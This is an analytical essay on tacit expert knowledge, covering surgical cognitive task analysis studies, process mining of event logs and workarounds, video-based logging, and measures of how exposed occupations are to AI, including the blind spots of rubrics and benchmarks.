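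Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three colorectal surgeons at the University of Southern California, each teaching a colonoscopy to a junior doctor. They told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. Afterwards each surgeon could go over the procedure again to add anything they had left out, and then had a longer interview. From the interviews, the researchers listed 26 essential steps and, separately, the decisions involved, then checked which of these each surgeon had mentioned while teaching. The surgeons mentioned 46 to 61 per cent of the steps, but explained how to do only 26 to 50 per cent. They mentioned 25 to 43 per cent of the decisions.

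The usual source of the 70 per cent figure is *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012). Ten trauma surgeons described how to insert a temporary tube, called a shunt, into the main artery of the thigh. Four described it from memory, five did so with instruments and visual aids, and one, chosen at random, had the full cognitive task analysis interview. The surgeons without the interview omitted nearly 70 per cent of the necessary decision steps. Clark and colleagues also report that the interview was about 70 per cent more complete and accurate than the other descriptions, which is a different claim. If the interview yields 100 decisions and a surgeon without it mentions 30, the surgeon has omitted 70 per cent, but the interview has produced more than three times as many decisions, not 70 per cent more.

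In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), three surgeons taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening in the front of the neck that lets a patient breathe. The researchers interviewed these three and three others, then settled on a list of 46 steps. While teaching, the surgeons omitted on average 71 per cent of the background knowledge, 51 per cent of the actions and 73 per cent of the decisions. The list had only five decisions, so they omitted an average of 3.6 of them. Overall, they omitted 60 per cent of the 46 steps.

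| Study | Surgeons tested | Source of the "complete" list | Share omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan and colleagues | 3 | Interviews with the same 3 | 39–54% of steps; 57–75% of decisions |
| Clark and colleagues | 9 | Apparently 1 interview, approved by an eleventh surgeon | Nearly 70% of decisions |
| *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* | 3 | Interviews, including 3 further surgeons | 51% of actions; 73% of decisions |

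The percentages depend heavily on these lists. Sullivan and colleagues found no agreed list for colonoscopy, so they made their own from the people they were testing. One analyst did the coding, and no second person checked it. The paper gives the number of decisions as 16 in one place and 14 in another, so a single decision moves a surgeon's score by six or seven percentage points. In the shunt study, if the interviewed surgeon's answers did supply the list, the interview was bound to look complete.

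A surgeon's measured omission rate also rises as the list of steps gets longer, even if the surgeon's teaching stays the same. Suppose a procedure has 100 steps and a surgeon mentions 30 of them while teaching. If one interview produces a list of 66 steps that includes those 30, the measured omission rate is 55 per cent. If two more interviews bring the list up to 96 steps, the rate rises to 69 per cent.

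Some omissions may not be lapses. The colonoscopy checklist includes obtaining the patient's consent, removing polyps, and an optional step. A surgeon might not mention consent because the junior doctor already knows about it, and might not mention removing polyps if the patient has none. Sullivan and colleagues attribute the omissions to automation, meaning that after years of practice experts perform a skill without conscious attention and can no longer recall the steps. That would agree with Polanyi and probably explains some of the gaps, but the percentages don't separate these from steps that were too obvious to mention.

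The surgeons' answers to the prompts are better evidence about the theories. In the 2014 study they described 44 per cent of the steps unprompted and 66 per cent with the interviewer's questions. So experts can describe a fair amount of what they leave out if somebody asks the right question. But these surgeons had been asked to explain their work and were willing to do so, and they still missed about a third of the steps, which the economists' cost argument doesn't explain very well.

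Even the finished lists leave things out. One decision on the colonoscopy list is to "determine how much you can push without causing harm". A junior doctor who reads this knows that there is a limit, but not what it feels like. Sullivan and colleagues would count a surgeon who said only that as having described the decision. Nonaka and Tsoukas disagreed about whether anyone can describe this kind of knowledge any better.

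The 70 per cent figure may not hold for accountants or lawyers, because all three studies were about surgical procedures and most of the surgeons worked in one city. It may not even hold for all medical procedures. Riggle, McCrory and colleagues (2013) note that inserting a central venous catheter, a tube into a large vein, is a linear process with well-documented steps, and suggest that such procedures may not need a full analysis. The studies do support the claim that capable, cooperative experts leave out a lot, and that they tend to leave out decisions and how to do a step more than what the step is.

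### Does teaching from the interviews work?

If the interviews recover something that matters, people who learn from them should do better. Campbell and colleagues tested this with 26 medical students and junior surgeons learning a neck procedure. They randomly assigned 12 to a course based on interviews with six surgeons and 14 to the usual course, which also had a lecture, a demonstration and guided practice. Expert surgeons who didn't know who had taken which course then watched them operate on a model. The interview group scored 17.75 out of 19 on average and the others 15.14, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The interview group was also more confident.

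There was no significant difference on a written test of knowledge. This result is weak evidence that the interviews taught people to do something a written test can't detect, because the paper gives the maximum score as 17 points but reports an average of 18.17 for one group.

The practical result also has a weakness, because some of the 2.6-point gap may come from preparing for the test. Campbell and colleagues built both the new course and the 19-point checklist from the interviews, so one group learned from the material that the examiners would use. That group's teacher was one of the interviewed surgeons, and its students had a printed guide to use during practice. The other group's teacher had seen none of the interview material. The effect still has some value, because the steps on the checklist, such as confirming that the tube is in the right place, are presumably ones that patients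 need.

Sullivan and colleagues knew of two earlier randomized studies in surgery, and both favoured cognitive task analysis. Clark's *Cognitive task analysis for expert-based instruction in healthcare* puts the average gain in learning at 45 per cent over other ways of analysing a task. Clark is a leading advocate of the method and a co-author of the colonoscopy study, the shunt study and Campbell's trial, so independent trials would be useful.

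In *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, Feldon and Stowe point out that earlier trials changed a course's content and design at the same time, so a course might have worked because it had better information or because it arranged the information better. They compared the two kinds of teaching in a continuing experiment and found that the more specific information from the interviews explained significantly more of the difference than its arrangement did. This supports the idea that what experts leave out is worth recovering.

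### Experts as authors of AI tests

Experts write many of the tasks in workplace benchmarks such as GDPval, and many of the rubrics and worked examples that developers use in training. An accountant writing a rubric for handling flagged invoices is in much the same position as the surgeon who describes an operation from memory. The rubric will probably include "identifies the difference of 20 units" and "states the correct amount to pay", but it may well leave out "considers whether the buyer changed the order by phone", because the accountant does this without thinking about it.

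If so, a model that never considers the phone call loses no marks. The rubric also gives no credit for stopping to ask about the order, and if another criterion rewards a prompt final answer, training will make the model less likely to ask. The score can't show the problem, because the training and the test share the same omission.

Omissions in the task itself are harder to spot. An expert who turns a real job into a test will naturally include the files that turned out to matter. Hua and colleagues warn about this kind of prepared dossier, and the expert could easily supply one without realizing that it reveals which files matter.

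A screen recording of a demonstration captures every click, including ones the expert would never think to mention, so it avoids some of the problems of describing work from memory. But it doesn't show the options the expert considered and rejected, and the surgeons were worse at reporting decisions than at reporting steps.

The 70 per cent omission rate may not apply to rubric-writers, who have advantages over a surgeon talking while operating. They can take their time, show a draft to colleagues, and test the rubric on bad answers to see whether any score well. A model may also do a step that the rubric omits. Textbooks cover consent before surgery, so a model will very likely mention it even if the rubric doesn't include it. The omissions that should worry developers are steps missing from both the rubric and the public record.

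At 30 hours of analysis for each hour of expertise, using full interviews to build a benchmark of 1,000 one-hour tasks would take 30,000 hours, or about fifteen years of one person's full-time work. It would take less time to have several experts write the rubric separately and then merge their versions. The three colonoscopy surgeons differed widely in how much they mentioned, and in the 2014 study even an interviewed surgeon gave only about two-thirds of the merged list. A merged rubric would include every step that at least one expert mentioned, but it would still miss steps that everyone in the profession takes for granted.

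## Process mining: what computer logs show and miss

When a clerk posts an invoice or a nurse enters a temperature, the software records the step and the time. This doesn't depend on anyone's memory, so the logs include routine steps that an expert would forget to mention. Process mining uses these records to reconstruct how work flows through an organisation. The review *Process mining applications in healthcare* contrasts it with older methods, which give a limited view because they rely on meetings, interviews and direct observation. Logs are limited too, since they contain only what passed through the software, but they cover thousands of cases, while an ethnographer can follow only a few people.

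### From a log to a graph

An event log needs three columns: the case, the activity and the time. The case is whatever the work is about. In *Utilizing process mining in quality management*, the cases are 617 patients whose radiotherapy one clinic planned over a year, and the activities are eight steps from the planning scan to the therapists' checks before treatment. In *Data-Driven Exploration of National Health Service Talking Therapies Care Pathways*, the cases are patients referred for therapy, and the activities are the stages between referral and discharge.

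An accounts office would probably use the invoice as the case. Here is the log for the air-filter invoice (A) and two others that arrived the same morning. Suppose the supplier took two days to return the clerk's call, and the software also logs arrivals and payments.

| Case | Activity | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A | received | Monday 09:00 |
| A | flagged | Monday 09:01 |
| A | released | Thursday 11:30 |
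| A | paid | Thursday 16:00 |
| B | received | Monday 09:10 |
| B | matched | Monday 09:11 |
| B | paid | Monday 16:00 |
| C | received | Monday 09:20 |
| C | flagged | Monday 09:21 |
| C | received | Tuesday 10:00 |
| C | matched | Tuesday 10:01 |
| C | paid | Tuesday 16:00 |

To build a graph, a program sorts each invoice's rows by time and draws an arrow from each step to the next. These twelve rows give nine arrows. The program then merges identical arrows, recording how many there were and the average time between the two steps.

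| Arrow | Count | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| received → flagged | 2 | 1 minute |
| received → matched | 2 | 1 minute |
| matched → paid | 2 | 6 hours 24 minutes |
| flagged → received | 1 | 24 hours 39 minutes |
| flagged → released | 1 | 74 hours 29 minutes |
| released → paid | 1 | 4 hours 30 minutes |

Process miners call this step discovery because it produces a picture of the process without anyone having described it. The arrow loops from "flagged" back to "received" because the supplier had to correct invoice C and send it again.

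The longest gap by far is the 74 hours between "flagged" and "released". On Monday the clerk phoned the supplier and left a message, and on Tuesday the clerk tried again. On Wednesday the supplier rang back and they talked for ten minutes. On Thursday the clerk spent twenty minutes with the warehouse colleague who found the carton. If each failed call took five minutes, the clerk did forty minutes of work. *Seeing the Signs of Workarounds* (Beerepoot, Lu and colleagues, 2021) defines waiting time as the time between two activities, so all 74 hours count as waiting. The graph would look the same if the invoice had lain in a tray until Thursday. A manager looking for delays would probably start with this one, and could shorten it by telling clerks not to make such calls.

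Conformance checking compares the log with the official procedure. Suppose the firm's manual says that nobody may pay an invoice that hasn't matched. Invoices B and C comply. The program reports invoice A as a violation, even though the firm received everything it paid for. Suppose the manual also tells clerks to phone the supplier before releasing a flagged invoice. The clerk who released invoice A did so, but the log doesn't record phone calls, so the program can't distinguish this clerk from one who released the invoice without reading it.

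The same problem affects a standard use of conformance checking. Beerepoot and colleagues give the example of a rule that two nurses must check a patient's medication. A log can show that two names were recorded for the entry, but not that both nurses looked at the dose.

### What turns up at scale

If each of the 617 radiotherapy patients had gone through the eight steps once, their log would contain 4,936 events. It contains 5,910, so at least 974 events repeat a step for the same patient. Some of these are probably rework, such as redoing a treatment plan that somebody sent back, and others may belong to a second course of treatment. The staff would have had trouble estimating the number of repeats from memory.

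*Performance Analysis of Emergency Room Episodes Through Process Mining* traces long emergency-room visits to particular groups of activities, including a loop in which some patients go through examination and treatment a second or third time. The paper suggests moving these patients to a separate unit when demand is high, so that they don't hold up everyone else, but doesn't test the idea. A doctor surely knows when a patient is on their third round of tests, but would find it much harder to know how often this happens across the department or how much it lengthens everyone's wait.

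Companies have used such findings to eliminate work. Egger (2024), in *New Data Sources for Process Mining*, reports that Siemens cut more than 10 million manual activities from its order-to-cash processes, which run from a customer's order to payment. That figure presumably counts steps that people carried out in the software, since phone calls between those steps would not have appeared in the log.

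Old logs also allow comparisons over time. *The Emergence and Evolution of Workarounds* (van der Waal, van de Weerd and colleagues, 2024) followed ten workarounds through 13 years of data from a large teaching hospital. Interviews could hardly replace the logs, because few nurses could say how often they had departed from a procedure ten years earlier.

### How complete the logs are

Making an event log takes a lot of work. *Event Log Generation* (Kampik and Weske, 2022) surveyed 32 employees of one large business software vendor, all of whom worked on process mining or related analysis. Twenty-six agreed that generating event logs takes significant effort, and 25 disagreed that data quality typically has no effect on that effort. Twenty-seven disagreed that a single database table holds the information a log needs, and nine said that a log typically draws on more than three systems. When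 asked whether businesses carry out processes exactly as their process models specify, 26 said no and two said yes.

The sample is small and from one company, and only one respondent had more than five years' experience of process mining. Most of the survey's statements were about joining up existing records, and none was about work that never reached a computer. The statement closest to the subject of missing information was that the usual software for extracting and combining data provides everything an event log needs. Eight people agreed, eleven disagreed and thirteen were neutral.

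People can also introduce errors when they decide what counts as a case. Kampik and Weske give the example of a hospital that wants to study medication for lower back pain. Its records all carry a patient number, so making each patient a case is convenient. But if a patient once took painkillers for a broken arm, the log would count those painkillers as treatment for the back. The second courses of radiotherapy would cause the same confusion.

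A 2012 manifesto on process mining rates the quality of logs on a five-level scale, which Wördehoff, Egger and colleagues (2025) summarize in *Beyond assumptions*. Logs at the third level or above are good enough to use. At the third level, software records events automatically but not systematically, and analysts can trust that the events in the log happened, but not that the log includes every event. The invoice log would easily meet this standard, because every row in it is true.

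Logs also tend to leave out the reasons for what people do. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes that hospital logs of who opened a patient's record, what they did there and when provide little context for interpreting an access. Other records can sometimes supply the reason. The paper reports that Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) used explanations based on hospital workflows to account for over 94 per cent of accesses. One such explanation might be that the patient had an appointment with the doctor who opened the record. But it is much easier to infer why a doctor opened a file than why they chose one treatment over another after reading it.

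### Workarounds in hospitals and firms

A workaround is a deliberate departure from procedure by someone still trying to achieve the procedure's purpose, so mistakes and fraud don't count. Researchers have mostly found workarounds by watching and interviewing people. Beerepoot and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of labour, that people may not reveal everything, and that it gives little idea of how often a workaround occurs.

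Their study combined the two approaches. They identified 51 workarounds in five Dutch healthcare organisations through observation and interviews. They then worked with staff at a sixth, a hospital that admits about 40,000 patients a year, to pick eight that looked feasible to trace in the data. They found signs of all eight, in logs of between 4,850 and 33,613 cases, and describe four in detail. Because they picked the eight for traceability, the study doesn't show what share of the 51 could be detected in logs.

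| Procedure | What the log contained | Reason nurses gave for such cases |
|---|---|---|
| Screen patients for malnutrition after admission | Arrival 15:39, screening 15:48, admission 18:24 | Screening early is more efficient |
| Enter vital signs as soon as they are measured, before 09:00 | Measured 08:00, entered 11:04 | Too little time before the doctors' visit, and too few portable computers |
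| Book a dietician if the malnutrition score is 3 or more | Score of 1, dietician booked anyway | The score misses some problems, such as difficulty swallowing |
| Nurses may place one-time medication orders in an emergency | Morphine order at 16:42, on a ward with unusually many such orders | The doctor was unavailable or not prepared to enter the prescription |

The reasons come from a survey of six nurses. The researchers could only have guessed at them from the log, which in some cases doesn't even show clearly what happened. Nurses type in the time of measurement themselves, so a nurse who measured at 08:00 and kept the figures on paper leaves the same rows as one who measured at 11:00 and typed "08:00". The morphine order, taken alone, looks like an ordinary emergency order. The researchers could only compare each ward's share of one-time orders with other wards' shares, and a ward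 with more emergencies would presumably stand out in the same way.

The malnutrition example shows how a simple conformance check can mislead. If the hospital counted only patients screened after admission, it would miss those screened earlier and wrongly conclude that staff had neglected to screen them. Beerepoot and colleagues recommend that analysts learn about the workarounds first and then look for them in the data.

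Some workarounds leave no trace in logs. Researchers had described six general types in purchasing and intake, and Beerepoot and colleagues note that only four seemed detectable in logs. Van der Waal (2022) identifies the clearest case, in which both the official process and the workaround take place outside the system. No log will record either, though an interviewer might still hear about the workaround. The clerk's phone call is close to this, because the accounting software logs the same two rows whether clerks are supposed to phone the supplier or write a letter.

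Conformance checking also needs an official procedure, and smaller firms often don't have a complete one. *Using process mining for workarounds analysis in context*, a study of a medium-sized company, found that incomplete official procedures made workarounds harder to detect and that people still had to interpret the results. In such a firm, neither the rules nor the departures from them are fully documented.

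### Recording clicks and windows

Task mining records what a worker does on screen between the entries in an event log, such as the windows they open, the buttons they click and the text they copy. *How Users Employ Workarounds in Software Forms* (2025) describes a common approach, in which researchers track the sequence of actions and keystrokes and compare it with the intended process.

A task-mining recording of the clerk's three days might show the clerk opening the supplier's contact page on Monday and Tuesday and going back to the invoice on Wednesday, followed by ten minutes without a click. An analyst could guess that the clerk was on the phone, but a coffee break would look much the same. The visit to the warehouse would leave another gap. Task mining would be more useful for a clerk who settled the matter by searching old e-mails, because the recording would include every step of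 that search.

The software-forms paper quotes a definition of workarounds that covers both using computers in ways they weren't designed for and avoiding them altogether. Task mining is well suited to capturing the first kind. If a form has no field for a phone order and the clerk types a note into the delivery address, the recording will include the note. It will miss a note written on paper, which produces no keystrokes.

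### Turning video into a log

Cameras can record work done without a computer, but a program has to convert the footage into rows with a case, an activity and a time. Earlier video methods, including one by three members of Wördehoff's team, could find only activities that somebody had listed in advance. An activity that nobody thought to list would be missing from the log, like the steps the surgeons left out.

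Wördehoff and colleagues therefore built a program that needs no such list. It describes each frame of the video by its visual features, then groups frames that look alike and are close together in time. A person names the groups, and the program turns each run of frames with the same name into an event with a start and an end. The researchers tested it on 20 videos of people assembling an IKEA TV bench and on five office scenes in which IT staff handed out or registered equipment. Its label for each second matched the human annotators' label 77 per cent of the time for the furniture videos and 71 per cent for the office scenes.

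The test was easier than real use would be, because the researchers told the program how many activities to look for, and the people naming the groups could use only the annotators' labels. The program still missed three of the 17 furniture activities entirely. These activities, such as pushing the table just before flipping it, usually lasted less than two seconds. The program also tended to merge steps that looked similar, such as picking up a piece of equipment and unpacking it. It found one activity that the annotators had not listed, inspecting a table leg, but the scoring counted this as an error.

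*Seeing the Process Through the Worker's Eyes*, a July 2026 preprint, instead uses language as an intermediate step between video and event logs. The footage came from cameras worn on the heads of 59 workers at six factories. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro generated a timed description of each video, and the pipeline combined these descriptions into a report on each factory, with a list of 55 to 131 activities, such as "load raw metal blank into die". OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then converted each description into events, using only the activities on that factory's list. This produced 322 logs with 10,698 events, without any human labelling.

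One author checked 42 of the events and judged 86 per cent of them correct. A second sample of 42 entries from the descriptions suggested that about 89 per cent of the work described was in the logs. The author compared the logs with the written descriptions, not with the video, so these figures don't count anything that Gemini misdescribed. The method also worked badly on recordings several hours long. In the seven longest, the events covered a median of only 1.2 per cent of the footage, and the paper excludes these recordings from its time calculations.

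The logs still showed a lot about work that no computer system had recorded. Tasks that did not change the product, such as carrying parts or cleaning, took up from 3.7 per cent of the time in one factory to 25.8 per cent in another. In a third, workers spent 10.8 per cent of their time patching defects in castings, which suggests a problem earlier in production. The pipeline's written report on that factory had not mentioned this rework. In another factory, workers lost little time overall, but they interrupted their main work about nine times an hour, for 15 seconds on average, probably because parts were not within easy reach.

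Drawing a useful graph of the work was harder. Workers fitted in cleaning and carrying whenever it suited them, so almost every recording had its own sequence of steps. A graph's fitness is how well it can reproduce the sequences in the log, and its precision falls as it allows more sequences that never occurred. Both run from 0 to 1. At the level of single activities, fitness was at least 0.95 but precision was between 0.06 and 0.27, so the graphs permitted almost any order. Grouping activities into broad phases raised precision to 0.59 at best. A complete log of flexible manual work may therefore not yield a procedure that anyone could follow.

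The logs also depend on the list of activities. If the list has no label for waiting or rework, the log will contain none, even if the camera recorded them. The instructions to GPT-5.4 also limited the log to "process-relevant operational events", which removed most of the waiting. In the invoice log, by contrast, the clerk's work appeared as waiting. The preprint suggests requiring every list to include transport, waiting, rework and inspection, so that a zero in the log means that analysts looked for that activity and found none.

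Workers doing the same job differed widely in how much of their time went to the main task. For five people finishing metal surfaces, the share ranged from 67 to 97 per cent. The paper treats such gaps as something to investigate and warns against judging individuals by them, since workstations that look identical may differ. An employer might do so anyway, which gives workers another reason to dislike being filmed.

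### What the camera leaves out

A video of the worker patching castings shows which holes they filled and which they left, but not why some holes were acceptable. One of the labels for the office videos was "chat", and Wördehoff's program recognized 55 per cent of the seconds with that label. Even a perfect program would have recorded the warehouse conversation as a single row, "chat, 10:50 to 11:10". An audio recording would add the words, but perhaps not why the clerk believed them.

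A model may not need the reasons, though, if the footage shows both the holes and which ones the worker filled, much as Spangher and colleagues' model learned from texts and verdicts. This should work best for judgements people make by eye. It would work less well for the chemical plant operators who noticed a new smell, or for a baker who goes by the feel of the dough.

Records of any kind also contain only situations that came up. In the air-filter case, the supplier had a good explanation and the clerk paid. A complete recording of those three days would not show which explanations the clerk would have refused, and refusals may be rare in a well-run office. An interviewer can ask the clerk about this directly. Logs and interviews miss different things, so a firm that wants to know how its clerks decide will probably need both.

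### When software acts on the log

AI systems now read logs as well as help make them. The 2026 paper on hospital records is about software that looks for unusual accesses, which may indicate misuse. If a doctor opens a stranger's file because a colleague asked for advice in the corridor, the log contains the access but not the request. Software trained on the log alone could easily misclassify this as snooping, and the doctor would then have to explain the request.

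Egger lists recommending the next best action among the uses of process mining. If an AI agent took such recommendations from the invoice log, they would never include phoning the supplier. An agent that learned from how long each route took could do even worse, because the clerk's route looks like three days of inactivity in the log, and releasing the invoice at once would seem to save all three days.

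Conformance checks would not necessarily catch this. Egger also describes a method that turns chatbots' conversations into event logs and measures how well the chatbots keep to a company's processes. The test is sensible, and it has an advantage over tests of human staff because everything a chatbot tells a customer is already in writing. But it can measure only agreement with the process the company has described. Suppose the official process allows the release of flagged invoices and leaves out the phone call. An agent that released every flagged invoice within a minute would conform perfectly and leave a complete log, even though it skipped a call that the clerks used to make and the firm had never written down.

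## Measures of which jobs AI can affect

Process mining needs a log, and no outsider has logs for every occupation, so economists who compare hundreds of jobs start from lists of tasks. They rate each task by how much a technology could speed it up or take it over, then average the ratings into a score for the job, called an exposure measure. The score doesn't predict job losses, because an accountant who works twice as fast may lose work or take on more clients. Raters usually see only a short description of the task, so a step the description leaves out affects the score only if a rater thinks of it.

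### One line per task

Most of these lists come from O\*NET. Its surveyors send questionnaires to people who work in an occupation, or to experts on it when workers are hard to reach. Respondents rate a draft list of tasks for relevance, frequency and importance, and can add missing tasks. They get much less prompting than the surgeons in the interview studies, who still left out about a third of the steps.

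The version of O*NET that Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) used for *GPTs are GPTs* listed 19,265 tasks for 1,016 occupations, or about 19 each. Most task statements are one sentence or less, as Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) note in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*. The list for bookkeeping clerks includes reconciling or reporting discrepancies in records. That describes the air-filter case accurately, but it doesn't mention that the clerk phones the supplier and asks the warehouse, that this takes most of the working time, or that the clerk has to decide whether to believe the supplier.

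O\*NET does cover spoken and manual work, such as negotiating contracts and repairing equipment. It names the work without explaining how people do it.

O\*NET also has 2,087 "detailed work activities", which are vaguer still and which several occupations can share. A casino cashier who cashes cheques and an online merchant who e-mails confirmations both "execute sales or other financial transactions", but Eloundou and colleagues point out that the cashier would do this in person and the merchant entirely on a computer. A rater who saw only the activity would have to give both the same score.

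### Routine tasks, abilities and patents

In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane classified tasks as routine or non-routine, and as manual or cognitive. Computers could take over the routine tasks because programmers could write down the rules. Much of the rest was hard to automate because people couldn't fully explain how they did it, a problem known as Polanyi's paradox.

Later researchers tried to anticipate which jobs computers could affect. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had experts label the occupations they felt sure about, then trained a program on those labels to estimate how easily computers could take over the others. Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell wrote a rubric for how well a task suits machine learning. Edward Felten and colleagues linked progress in AI to the abilities that O\*NET lists for each occupation. Michael Webb compared the wording of task descriptions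 with that of patents.

These measures can miss unstated steps in different ways. Webb's method can't count a phone call that the task description omits, because there are no words to match. Frey and Osborne's experts could have considered the call, but only for jobs they knew well. Felten's measure doesn't use task statements, so it provides little information about any particular step.

The measures also disagree with each other. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, reports a correlation of only 0.31 between Webb's scores and Felten's, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall together perfectly. After allowing for the other measures, Eloundou and colleagues found that the occupations they rated as more exposed had, if anything, slightly lower scores from Frey and Osborne. Some disagreement is reasonable because the measures concern different technologies, but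 a policymaker could get quite different lists of threatened jobs depending on which measure they picked.

### Halving the time

Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, wrote the rubric that most later work builds on. It asks whether a language model could halve the time a task takes, with no loss of quality that the recipient would notice or care about. They concede that the 50 per cent threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The rater imagines a worker of average skill with a laptop and OpenAI's best model of the time, which could take in about 2,000 words and knew nothing from the past year. There are four labels:

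- **E0, no exposure:** the model can't halve the time at equal quality. This includes tasks that need a lot of human interaction, such as demonstrations in person.
- **E1, direct exposure:** a chat window alone can halve the time, as with translating, editing, or summarizing a document of medium length.
- **E2, exposure through added software:** the chat window isn't enough, but it is easy to imagine software built on the model that would halve the time, such as a program that searches a company's own documents.
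- **E3, exposure through images:** the worker would also need a system that can read or create images. The analysis merges this label with E2.

The preferred score for an occupation is the share of its tasks labelled E1 plus half the share labelled E2. E2 tasks get half weight because the new software they need takes extra investment. Tasks that O\*NET calls "core" count double. Here is the calculation for a simplified accounts clerk, with invented tasks and labels.

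| Task | Weight | Label | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to suppliers about bills | 2 | E1 | 2 |
| Match invoices with purchase orders | 2 | E2 | 1 |
| Reconcile or report discrepancies | 2 | E2 | 1 |
| Record payments in the accounts system | 2 | E2 | 1 |
| Summarize the month's spending | 1 | E1 | 1 |
| Open and sort the post | 1 | E0 | 0 |

The clerk's tasks score 6 out of a possible 10, or 0.6. The score would be 0.3 if only E1 tasks counted and 0.9 if E2 tasks counted in full, so how much of the job AI can affect depends heavily on how soon somebody builds the software.

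Eloundou and colleagues had people and GPT-4 apply the rubric. The researchers estimated that 80 per cent of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 per cent in occupations with at least half. GPT-4 labelled every task of accountants and auditors E1 or E2. People and GPT-4 chose the same label about two-thirds of the time, and both tended to have trouble labelling meetings, negotiations, decisions and counselling, where much of the work is talk or judgement.

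### When the hard part isn't in the statement

In the air-filter case, the clerk spent forty minutes on the phone and in the warehouse. Suppose the clerk also spent twenty minutes at a desk comparing documents and writing up the result, and that software could save twelve of those. A rater who reads "reconcile or report discrepancies" and pictures only the desk work will estimate a 60 per cent saving and choose E2. But the whole task took an hour, so the saving is 20 per cent and the label should be E0. Correcting that label lowers the clerk's score from 0.6 to 0.5.

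Raters who do think of the conversation may still assume the task can be done without it. In one of the rubric's worked examples, "Negotiate purchases or contracts" gets E2 because each party could transcribe its point of view and have a model resolve the dispute. The explanation includes the caveat that many people would have to adopt new tools. This procedure would also replace the negotiation with something different, and an experienced buyer might say that the most useful thing in a negotiation is what the other side is reluctant to put in writing.

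The method can also overrate a job's exposure because of tasks that are on the list. Eloundou and colleagues note that it rates barbers as fairly highly exposed because it doesn't weight tasks by importance, so bookkeeping presumably counts about as much as cutting hair.

They say it is unclear whether a list of tasks systematically omits skills that a job tacitly requires, and that if the breakdown into tasks is not a valid picture of most work, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". That seems too harsh, because an incomplete list can still show correctly that translators are more exposed than roofers. It is much less reliable for comparing two office jobs, whose differences may lie in the parts the list omits.

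The scores also reflect a chatbot from 2023. In *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), Lund, Euyang and colleagues complain that policy analyses still use the scores without adopting newer methods, even though the scores capture particular systems at a particular moment.

### Rating tacit knowledge directly

Schaal's October 2025 index is meant to measure how automatable a task is in principle. Three AI models scored O\*NET's tasks from 0 (hardest to automate) to 2 (easiest) on four questions: how much trained workers differ in performance, how much digital data exists about the task, how much tacit knowledge it needs, and how much of an advantage the human brain has. An occupation's score is the average of the four, with core tasks again counting double.

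The rubric for tacit knowledge gives one example at each level:

| Score | Tacit knowledge needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | High: mostly senior people with years of experience do it | Inspect event venues to check that they meet a customer's requirements |
| 1 | Moderate: people at the middle level can do it adequately | Coordinate catering, transport and other services for an event |
| 2 | Minimal: beginners can do it by following clear procedures | Enter data from paper forms into spreadsheets |

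The explanation for the venue inspection is perceptive. It includes two points missing from O\*NET's statement, that customers often don't spell out what they want, and that venues try to hide problems, so the inspector has to know where to look.

Management, science and engineering occupations scored as the most exposed, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least. Schaal's scores correlated at 0.72 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, although the two studies used very different questions. Jobs that looked easy to automate on the other three factors tended to need more tacit knowledge. Better-paid occupations also needed more tacit knowledge, which Schaal sees as consistent with AI hurting beginners more than senior staff.

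But the rubric makes that result likely by definition, because it equates tacit knowledge with the work of senior professionals, who earn more. Much of what a senior tax lawyer knows is in print, and a new warehouse worker may soon pick up habits that nobody has ever described. Reconciling a discrepancy would probably score 1 or 2 because it is a junior clerk's job, although recognizing a bad excuse is about as tacit as office work gets. The rubric lists its example closest to Polanyi's idea, adjusting machinery by feel and sound, under data abundance instead.

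Averaging the four questions weakens the measure further. A task that needs a great deal of tacit knowledge, and so gets 0 on that question, still averages 1.5 out of 2 if it gets 2 on the other three. A score that high makes sense only where the data contains what the expert relied on.

The prompt also told the models to "Base your scores on the task description alone" and to consider what the task fundamentally requires. The models' scores differed less on tacit knowledge than on the other three questions, but the models were trained on much the same public text, so they could easily share a mistake. Schaal did not have people check the scores but recommends doing so.

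### A simulated worker

EconEvals, which Wan and colleagues released in July 2026, has a model list the steps of a task before estimating how much time AI could save on them. The model plays a worker being interviewed by a labour economist. It invents a job title, an employer and years of experience, describes the task in detail, and breaks it into steps with a time for each. It then sees a sample request to a chatbot and the chatbot's answer, and estimates how many minutes that kind of help would save on each step. Another pass removes steps that don't belong to the task. The researchers run the whole process three times and take the median saving.

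The paper prints one result in full, for the O\*NET computer programmer task of writing, analysing, reviewing and rewriting programs. The steps are shortened here.

| Step | Minutes | Saved |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify the requirements with the product manager | 30 | 10 |
| Review the existing code and documentation | 45 | 10 |
| Draw a diagram of the workflow | 60 | 25 |
| Define data models and interfaces | 40 | 17 |
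| Write pseudocode for the core algorithm | 45 | 25 |
| Split the work into subtasks and estimate the effort | 20 | 10 |
| Walk colleagues through the design | 25 | 8 |
| Revise and publish the design document | 25 | 10 |

Before irrelevant steps are removed, these add up to 290 minutes, of which AI would save 115, or about 40 per cent. Wan and colleagues call a task moderately exposed if AI saves at least a quarter of the time and highly exposed if it saves at least half, so this one would be moderately exposed.

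Spelling out the steps of a task can greatly change the estimated saving. For a restaurant host who takes reservations, the estimate was 80 to 100 per cent under a recent rubric but 0 to 25 per cent in the simulation. This was partly because the host also has to update the waiting list and ring people when a table comes free, and a chatbot that isn't connected to other systems can't help much with either.

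In the simulation, 46.6 per cent of 857 occupations had at least half of their tasks moderately or highly exposed, compared with 68.7 per cent under the rubric, a 2026 update of Eloundou's. Wan and colleagues conclude that their method gives a better estimate of what current models can do. It probably does, but the gap of 22 percentage points has more than one cause. The rubric assumes that models are good at tasks such as data analysis and idea generation, while the simulation shows the model an actual answer from a chatbot. Some of the gap may therefore come from the simulation's more modest assumptions about AI, rather than from steps that the rubric missed.

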